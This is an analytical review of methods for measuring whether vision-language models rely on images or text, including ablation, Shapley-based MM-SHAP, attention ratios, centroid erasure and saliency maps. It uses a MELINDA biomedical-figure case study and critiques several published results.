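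The result was quite different on seven classification tasks built from social media posts. On six of them, EMAP did essentially as well as the best model with access to interactions. On one set of tweets labelled by sentiment, a model that could use interactions between text and image scored 80.9%, against 76.1% for a simple additive model. The better model's EMAP scored 80.7%, so almost all of the 4.8-point gain came from better use of each input separately. The same could be true of VL-BERT's lead over the unimodal models on MELINDA, but nobody has checked. With 578 test items, the check would need 334,084 runs of the model, or fewer on random subsets.

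EMAP doesn't show whether a model uses the image, because performance stays the same both for a model that ignores the image and for one that adds a large image score to a large text score. EMAP also has the problem of unusual inputs, since most of the image-text combinations are mismatched. A small drop in performance describes one model on one dataset, so it doesn't prove that combining the inputs could never help on the task.

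### Dividing the credit between image and text

Removing one input at a time gives odd results when the inputs overlap. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players, take every combination into account. With two inputs, the value of the text is:

φ(text) = ½ [f(text) − f(nothing)] + ½ [f(both) − f(image)]

Here f is the model's output score when it receives only the named inputs. The table applies this to three imaginary models, each of which scores 0 with no input and 1 with both the image and the text.

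| Model | Text alone | Image alone | Drop without text | Drop without image | Shapley value of text | Shapley value of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs both inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses only text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing one input at a time makes the model in the top row appear to use neither input. The Shapley values correct this, but they are the same for a model that needs both inputs and one that can answer from either alone, so the drops from removing each input are worth reporting too.

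Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, calculate a Shapley value for each word token and each image patch, and then the share that belongs to the text:

text share = sum of |φ| over text tokens / sum of |φ| over all tokens

They take absolute values because a token that lowers the score also influences the model. They mask words with the mask token and set the pixels of masked patches to zero before any detector runs, so that no box can contain information about those patches. They choose the number of patches to match the length of the text, usually 16.

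Parcalabescu and Frank's measure doesn't require the answer to be correct, which they consider essential because a model may use the image and still get the answer wrong. Accuracy can also mislead when the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject it when the photograph is removed, so accuracy stays the same even if the model used the photograph.

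On a benchmark of captions and slightly altered captions, the average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. LXMERT therefore relied more on the image, ALBEF relied more on the text, and CLIP relied on both about equally.

These percentages are estimates, because the method samples only 81 of the roughly one trillion possible combinations of 40 tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank expect the sampling errors to average out over a dataset, but the method takes absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Noise therefore adds to both totals, which may pull the shares towards 50% when the two inputs have similar numbers of tokens.

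Newer models that write their answers relied much more on the text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions about photographs and found text shares of 85% to 97%. The image contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they gave them. Some of the text's large share is unavoidable because the models need the question to answer it.

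### Why measures of importance disagree

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, summed the gradients for each input in versions of ViLBERT and VisualBERT trained to detect hateful memes. Averaged over 500 memes, the totals were 3.0 to 3.2 for the text and 4.1 to 7.7 for the image. They concluded that the image contributes more than the text.

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion by analyzing attention weights. In UNITER, the classification token attended more to the text than to the image, especially in the middle layers. Later papers sometimes apply this finding to LXMERT too, but Cao and colleagues measured it only in UNITER, because LXMERT's design doesn't let the classification token attend to both inputs.

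These studies used different models and tasks, so they could both be right. But measures also disagree about a single model. For LXMERT, Parcalabescu and Frank report the following:

| Measure | Task | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left after removing the input | questions about photographs | 8% | 31% |
| Perceptual score | questions about photographs | 41.6 | 32.5 |
| MM-SHAP share | questions about photographs | 51.5% | 48.5% |
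| MM-SHAP share | judging altered captions | 41.9% | 58.1% |

Text matters more than the image, according to the top two rows, but MM-SHAP finds the two inputs almost equally important on the same task and the image more important on another. The 8% figure is low partly because the text contains the question. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that such a result reflects the task more than the model.

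Hee and colleagues say their result agrees with the ablation study by Frank and colleagues. But that study measured how much one input helps predict the other, not how much each contributes to a label.

#### The number of tokens

Hee and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for their own result. Each meme had 100 image regions but only about 14 words on average. Dividing ViLBERT's totals by these counts gives about 0.04 per region and 0.23 per word, so the text now appears more than five times as important. (Splitting words into several tokens would narrow the gap.)

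*When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal in attention. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image received 54.4% of the attention on the input. But the image had 3,584 tokens and the text had only 119, so the average text token received about 33 times as much attention as the average image token. One could use these figures to argue that the model relies more on the image or more on the text, depending on whether one compares total attention or attention per token.

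Dividing attention by the number of tokens doesn't reliably show which input a model prefers, because the number of tokens is partly arbitrary. Wu, Tang and colleagues repeated the non-text tokens in several models, which added no information. In a model for graphs (networks of linked items), the average text token originally received 0.2 times as much attention as the average graph token. With ten copies of the graph tokens, it received 1.35 times as much, so the apparent preference switched to text.

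They also removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that the vision encoder attended to most. The ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy hardly changed (33.2% before and 33.7% after). This ratio can therefore change a lot with little effect on accuracy.

Finally, to compare the ratio with an ablation, they sorted questions into five groups by how strongly attention favoured text, then removed the images. In the group with the strongest preference for text, accuracy fell from 30% to 10%. In the group with the weakest, it rose from 15% to 20%. Removing the images therefore hurt accuracy most in the group where, judging by the attention ratio, they should have mattered least. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests small groups, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

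### Models that answer without the image

Sim and colleagues review research on modality collapse, in which a model fails to use one input and relies on the other. They conclude that it happens often and that text usually dominates.

A model may make little use of the image for four reasons, which can overlap. The dataset may make some answers easy to guess. In a 2021 study of counting by Parcalabescu and colleagues, a model answered "two" 51% of the time. The model's design may favour text. The training signal may be too coarse or unreliable, as with the detector labels that agreed with people only 38% of the time. Finally, the task may be solvable without the image.

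Sim and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Zhu and colleagues tested models that follow written directions through a building. Masking the words sharply reduced performance, but masking all the visual tokens did not, although navigation should depend on what is in view.

The survey treats a unimodal model matching a joint one as a sign of collapse, but this is weaker evidence than ablation. SciBERT's 87% on MELINDA's coarse interaction labels shows that captions are usually enough to predict those labels, but VL-BERT may still use the figure when it has one. Conversely, a joint model's higher score doesn't prove that it uses the images. Sim and colleagues note that adding an image pathway gives a model more trainable parameters, so it may improve even if the images are irrelevant.

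The problem persists in recent models. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues from the same year in which leading models wrote detailed clinical findings for images they were not given. The models also got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays.

### Centroid erasure

Paruchuri and colleagues developed a less drastic ablation that keeps every token but removes its fine detail. They ran each model on 2,000 photographs and sorted the internal representations of its tokens into 256 clusters. The average of a cluster is its centroid. During the test, they moved each token towards the nearest centroid:

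x′ = μ + α(x − μ)

x is the token's representation and μ is the centroid. Setting α = 1 leaves the token unchanged, while setting α = 0 replaces it with the centroid, leaving only the information about which of 256 types it belongs to.

They applied this to seven open models on six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles such as judging depth or spotting a forged image. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost, and the average loss across all seven.

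| Model | Image tokens replaced | Text tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.9 | 29.4 |
| Average of seven models | 6.5 | 25.9 |

Replacing the text reduced performance four times as much on average as replacing the image, even though the answers to these puzzles lie in the image. Replacing the text reduced it more in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and task. InternVL2.5-8B even improved slightly without the fine detail of its image tokens.

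The replaced text includes the question, the instructions and the answer options, so the model may no longer have a usable task, and the result doesn't show that the text provides four times as much evidence. A test with yes-or-no questions rules out the loss of answer letters as an explanation, but replacing the text still damages the question. In that test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 50.0%, the level of guessing, when its text tokens were replaced, and was 85.8% when its image tokens were replaced.

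The choice of layer also affects the comparison. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced text tokens at layer 12 and image tokens at layer 16. In an exploratory test, replacing image tokens lowered the score by 22 points at the output of the vision encoder but by only 2 points at layer 16, probably because the text tokens already contain much of the relevant image information by then. If so, replacing text at layer 12 also removes some visual information, and the comparison understates how much the models depend on the image.

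The researchers also tried to improve the original model by running it with and without the fine detail of its text, then moving its answer scores further from those of the damaged version. With one fixed setting, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on the six tasks by 3.3 points, with gains on four tasks and small losses on two. The gains varied between models and tasks, so they are limited evidence that the text had been reducing the models' use of the image.

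The small drop in performance from replacing image tokens also depends on the task. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, replacing either kind of token made performance collapse. A biomedical figure with panel letters and labelled axes may be more like those documents than like BLINK's puzzles.

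## Weighing saliency maps against accuracy

Most comparisons of unimodal and joint models don't include ablations. They give an accuracy score for each model and a few saliency maps, and the reader has to judge whether the difference in the maps explains the difference in accuracy. In the MELINDA study, a caption-only model is nearly as accurate as the joint model, so there is little difference in accuracy for the maps to explain.

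### The accuracy gap in MELINDA

On the coarse interaction labels, VL-BERT scored 19.7 percentage points higher than the image-only ResNet-101. Wu and colleagues compare accuracy gaps like this one with the 20-point difference in how often the two models attended to the correct panel in 20 sampled items. The obvious interpretation is that VL-BERT gets more answers right because it attends to the correct panel more often.

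The arithmetic doesn't support that reading, even if the count is exactly right. Suppose VL-BERT finds the correct panel on an extra 20% of the test items. ResNet-101 labels 70% of all items correctly, so if the extra items are typical, it got only 30% of them wrong, which is 6% of the test set. Finding the panel could then add at most 6 points. To add 19.7 points, ResNet-101 would have to have gotten almost all of the extra items wrong.

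RoBERTa, a text-only model, scored 88.60% on the same labels without receiving a single figure. The other label sets show a similar pattern:

| Labels | ResNet-101 | Best text-only model | VL-BERT | Share of the gap that text alone closes | VL-BERT's lead over text, in test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, coarse | 63.84% | 77.70% | 78.02% | 98% | 2 |
| Interaction, coarse | 70.24% | 88.60% | 89.96% | 93% | 8 |
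| Participant, fine | 50.87% | 64.90% | 66.49% | 90% | 9 |
| Interaction, fine | 29.20% | 67.10% | 74.65% | 83% | 44 |

VL-BERT may still use the figures, but better use of them is needed to explain only the last 1.4 points on the coarse interaction labels.

Even those 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. RoBERTa got about 66 of the 578 items wrong and VL-BERT about 58. The difference would be significant in an exact paired test only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than 12 items. For that to happen, RoBERTa would have to have missed at least 56 of the roughly 58 items that VL-BERT missed. On the validation items for the coarse participant labels, RoBERTa was about 2 points ahead of VL-BERT.

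Wu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network that reads a caption one word at a time. It scored 68.02% on the coarse interaction labels, slightly below ResNet-101. RoBERTa scored 20.6 points higher than the LSTM, and both models used the same captions and no figures. A better text model alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between VL-BERT and ResNet-101.

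On the fine interaction labels, however, the figures may well contribute something. VL-BERT's lead over the best text-only model is about 44 items there, which would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) even if the two models never failed on the same item. That lead is too large to be an accident of which items were in the test set, but it was much smaller on the validation items, so another training run might change it. Two simpler models that combine figures with captions also beat the text-only models, by about 3 points.

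The published image maps are all for coarse labels. Maps for the fine interaction labels, where there is a gain to explain, would have been more useful.

### Attention on the right area and a wrong answer

A saliency map can highlight the right part of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, testing LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models with questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text. People had drawn a box around the part of each image that contains the answer.

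For every layer, the researchers compared the attention that an average image token received inside the box and outside it, separating questions the model answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly. The early layers attended mostly to the question. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the box received much more attention than the rest, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Attention in the deep layers located the evidence quite well. On 100 questions, the researchers ranked the layers of six models by AUROC, a measure of how well each layer's attention picked out the area inside the box. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 28 layers averaged 80%, and the best three averaged 89%. Across the six models, the best layers averaged between 80% and 92%.

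Liu and colleagues compare right and wrong answers using curves, but give no number for how well attention separates the two, so attention might still be a weak sign of correctness. The phrase "seeing but not believing" also assumes that a model that attends to the right evidence has seen the right answer, but a model can attend to the correct line of a receipt and still misread a digit.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The researchers edited pictures of familiar things to change a well-known number, for example by adding a fifth ring to the Audi logo, and asked models to count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "4", although its last layer attended strongly to all five rings. The paper shows attention maps for several images but doesn't report how often attention fell on the right area.

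The Audi map fits two explanations equally well, because both require the model to attend to the logo. The model may have detected five rings and then overridden that information, or it may have recognised the logo and relied on a learned association between Audi and four rings.

The same study also showed that the visual information was available. A simple classifier given only a vision encoder's output could tell how many legs an animal had with 95% accuracy. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for the count deeper inside two Qwen models, using a small classifier trained for each layer to predict the count from the model's internal state just before the model answers. Among cases where the model gave the familiar but wrong number, the classifier at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter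 model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In later layers, the familiar number became dominant.

This is better evidence than a heat map because it concerns the count itself, not only where the objects are. But a classifier can extract information from a network that the network never uses.

Some questions can't be answered from the image alone. In *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four models about famous people, places, paintings and logos, and about plants and animals. A typical question was which instrument the person in the photograph plays. The researchers first checked whether the model recognised the subject by requiring it to accept the correct name and reject three wrong ones.

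On 37% to 64% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the subject but couldn't answer even when the question named it. On another 13% to 21%, it recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. A saliency map centred on the subject could look correct in all these cases without helping to explain the error.

The same researchers tested which internal signals predict, before a model answers, whether the answer will be right. They scored each signal by how well it picked out the correct answers without including wrong ones.

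| Signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internal states of the last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 |
| Those states combined with attention weights | 55.3 |
| Attention weights alone | 50.5 |
| Internal state of the last image token | 36.0 |
| Chance | 29.6 |

Attention weights predicted correctness better than chance, but internal states alone predicted it better. The weights covered only attention from the last prompt tokens to the few tokens just before them, so the result doesn't test image maps directly. None of these studies measured how well an image map predicts whether an answer is correct, which a reader would need to know before using the map in place of accuracy.

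### Changing where a model attends

If attention to the right area helps a model answer, increasing that attention should improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried to increase it by editing the image. They selected the 10% of layers that had best located the evidence and averaged their attention into a map. They removed isolated bright patches from the map, blurred it and used it to darken the image where attention was low. At their usual setting, an area with no attention keeps half its brightness. They then gave the model the edited image and asked the question again.

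The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models, by 5.67 points on average, with gains ranging from 3.6 to 11.1 points. The researchers conclude that the models already locate the evidence internally but underuse it.

The largest gain doesn't support that conclusion. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT model gained the most, but its highlights came from the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT took too much memory. The same is true of the other LLaVA-NeXT model and both InternVL models. The results for these four show that a model can benefit from another model's attention. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average.

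The new prompt is another possible cause. Along with the edited image, the model received an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction could help by itself in tasks where the correct answer is text in the image. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that asks the model to focus on the relevant evidence, and it changed the share of exact matches by less than a point in every model, but its wording was different.

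The paper's scores also don't fit its definitions. It reports both exact matches and token F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. An exact match gets full marks on both measures, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches. Yet the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model scores 38.5 for exact matches and 33.3 for F1 before any highlighting. The researchers must have counted exact matches more loosely than they defined them, perhaps by accepting any answer that contains the correct one. Changes in the length or form of the answers could then affect the two scores differently, which may be why the prompt about relevant evidence raised the model's F1 by 5.1 points but its exact matches by only 0.4.

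The study's most important missing control is a highlight in a random place. One of its baselines comes close, because it masks the image according to the last layer's attention, which in some models locates the evidence hardly better than chance (an AUROC of 50).

| Model | Source of the highlight | AUROC | Gain in exact match | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | last layer | 51.2 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
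| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | selected layers | 80.0 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | last layer | 58.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | selected layers | 81.2 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

In the larger Gemma model, a poorly placed highlight produced about two thirds of the gain in exact matches and more than three quarters of the gain in F1. In the smaller model, a highlight placed almost at random produced most of the gain in F1 but little of the gain in exact matches. The two methods also differ in how they mask the image, so the table can't replace a proper control. Still, the results suggest that some of the improvement doesn't depend on highlighting the evidence.

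Other researchers have changed attention inside the model instead of editing the image, with mixed results. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) used artificial pictures with controlled variation in the number, colour and texture of the objects. Counting improved modestly when the researchers changed the weight that layers of the language model give to image tokens. In Saliency-R1, Gong and colleagues report gains from rewarding saliency inside human-drawn boxes. *Self-Saliency* (2026) also reports gains, but *Seen but Unsaid* (November 2026) found none from strengthening attention.

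#### Training on the wrong regions

*A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows why even a clear gain needs a control. It examined methods that train a model to rely on the regions people consider relevant to a question. These methods had brought large gains on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to guess the usual answer does badly on the test.

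When the researchers repeated the training with irrelevant or random regions, accuracy rose about as much as with relevant ones. They concluded that the extra training objective worked as regularisation, making it harder for the model to fit the common answers in the training data, whichever regions were used. A simpler penalty that required no human annotations brought the model close to the best results at the time.

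Researchers could run the same test on Saliency-R1 by rewarding the model for saliency inside boxes taken from a different image and keeping everything else the same. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not come from attending to the right evidence, even though the model trained with the correct boxes would produce better-looking maps.

### When accuracy misleads

Accuracy also has a serious weakness, because it measures performance only on the test data. Vo, Dang and colleagues first gave five leading models of 2025 ordinary pictures of the animals, logos, flags and game boards in their study, and all five answered every question correctly. On the edited pictures, including optical illusions and patterned grids, the models averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar but wrong one. The animal pictures were clear to people, who counted the legs correctly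 94% of the time after seeing a picture for two seconds.

A test set of ordinary photographs would therefore have given these models full marks for counting legs, when they could get the answer by recognising the animal. The researchers discovered this by changing the images, without needing a saliency map. A second change revealed part of the cause. When they removed or altered the background, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar wrong answers fell to 35%. The Qwen maps in the study, which peaked on the rings and legs, gave no hint that the background could matter so much. (Qwen was not among the five models in the background test.)

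Saliency maps have also revealed shortcuts that accuracy scores did not show. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard set of photographs. In some of its saliency maps, the highest values were on a line of text in the corner of the picture that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. It also appeared in the test photographs, so relying on it improved the classifier's accuracy.

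An experiment confirmed the shortcut that the map suggested. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph once the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture.

The best argument for making saliency maps is that they can show researchers what to test. Nobody would have thought to remove the tag without a reason to suspect it, and an overall accuracy score doesn't provide one. The maps drew the researchers' attention to one corner of the image, where removing the tag was an easy and decisive test.

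But the tag was unusually easy to recognize as a shortcut because it was small, always in a similar place, and obviously unrelated to horses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases. They planted artificial signals in training images so that they knew which models relied on them, then checked whether saliency maps and other explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, particularly when the signal was a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't.

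Biomedical figures allow both kinds of shortcut. A map could expose an image-only model that relies on the typeface of panel letters. If the model relied on the slight blur that one publisher's image compression leaves everywhere, the map might be flat, or it might highlight the blots because they have the strongest edges, which would look right to an expert. A sensible-looking map is therefore a poor reason to skip an experiment that a strange map would justify.

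### Choosing a model for similar data

If IntAct's curators want a model to label more figures from the same journals, they should mainly compare accuracy on articles the models haven't seen. The new figures will contain the same shortcuts as the test set, so relying on those shortcuts does no harm. If the choice is between VL-BERT and RoBERTa for the coarse interaction labels, the test results give almost no reason to prefer either. The curators might then decide based on model size, training time and the data each model needs. VL-BERT has fewer than half as many parameters as RoBERTa (156 million against 355 million), but it took 6 to 8 hours to train, compared with 2 to 4 for the text-only models, and it needs the figures as well as the captions.

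The curators should also look at accuracy for each label. Two of the seven coarse participant labels cover 93% of IntAct's original records, so a model could fail on the other five and still score well overall.

A difference between the maps matters here only if it predicts a difference in accuracy. If the joint model's maps highlight one panel and the image-only model's maps are scattered, the joint model's accuracy advantage should be greatest on figures with many panels. The curators can test this by comparing the models' accuracy separately on single-panel and multi-panel figures. If the advantage is the same in both groups, the maps are not useful for choosing a model.

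### Expecting different data

Accuracy on the old test set is a weaker guide if the model must label figures from new journals or from laboratories that present their results differently. Saliency maps are more useful here because they can help predict what might go wrong. For example, if a model's maps often peak on panel letters, we would expect its accuracy to fall when the lettering changes.

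The direct test is to redraw the letters in another typeface, change nothing else and run the model again. A fall in accuracy would confirm that the model relies on the style of the letters. If accuracy stays the same, either the bright spots in the saliency map were harmless or the model was reading the letters to find the panel, as it should.

A researcher should also keep all the figures from some journals out of training and test the models on those, which MELINDA's split doesn't allow. This test measures the combined effect of every difference between journals, including shortcuts that no map has revealed. Redrawing the letters tests only one suspected cause but identifies it much more clearly. Sensible-looking maps shouldn't count in either model's favor before these tests are done.

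### Explaining a gain in accuracy

People are most tempted to use saliency maps when a joint model outperforms unimodal models and they want to know why. They should first compare the joint model with the best available text-only model, as MELINDA does, to see how much of the gain the image could explain. If the joint model improves on the text-only model by only a few test items, there is little for a saliency map to explain.

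If a substantial gain remains, as with the fine interaction labels, the next step is to test whether it depends on the figures by swapping in figures from items with other labels. If VL-BERT kept its whole lead over the text-only model with the swapped figures, the lead would have to come from better processing of the captions, and any difference between the image maps would be irrelevant to it.

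Once the figures are known to matter, researchers can use the maps to form a specific hypothesis, that VL-BERT gets more answers right because it uses the panel its map highlights. VL-BERT must have correctly answered at least 44 or so items with fine interaction labels that the best text-only model got wrong. A researcher could cover the highlighted panel in the figure for each of these items, count how many answers become wrong, and then do the same with another panel of similar size.

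The second count is essential because VL-BERT got all these items right, some probably by a narrow margin, and a disturbance can only turn right answers into wrong ones. If the hypothesis is right, covering the highlighted panel should cause many more errors than covering another one. It should also cause fewer errors on items that the text-only model got right, because the caption is enough to determine those answers.

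An easier check reuses the existing maps and answers. The researcher would mark the correct panel in all 578 test figures, then compare VL-BERT's accuracy when its map peaks inside that panel with its accuracy when the map peaks elsewhere. The 20 sampled items are far too few for this, since a model with 90% accuracy would get only about two of them wrong. A large difference in accuracy would be encouraging but not decisive, because simple figures may make it easier both to find the right panel and to label the figure correctly.

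If the two models' maps differ, the researcher also has to check that the difference exceeds the retraining baseline. But similar maps don't rule out a real difference in how the models reach their answers. When Sikarwar and Kreiman shuffled the words of their questions, ViLBERT lost 16 points of accuracy while its image maps hardly changed. A joint model could likewise gain 16 points by using word order better without any change in its image maps.
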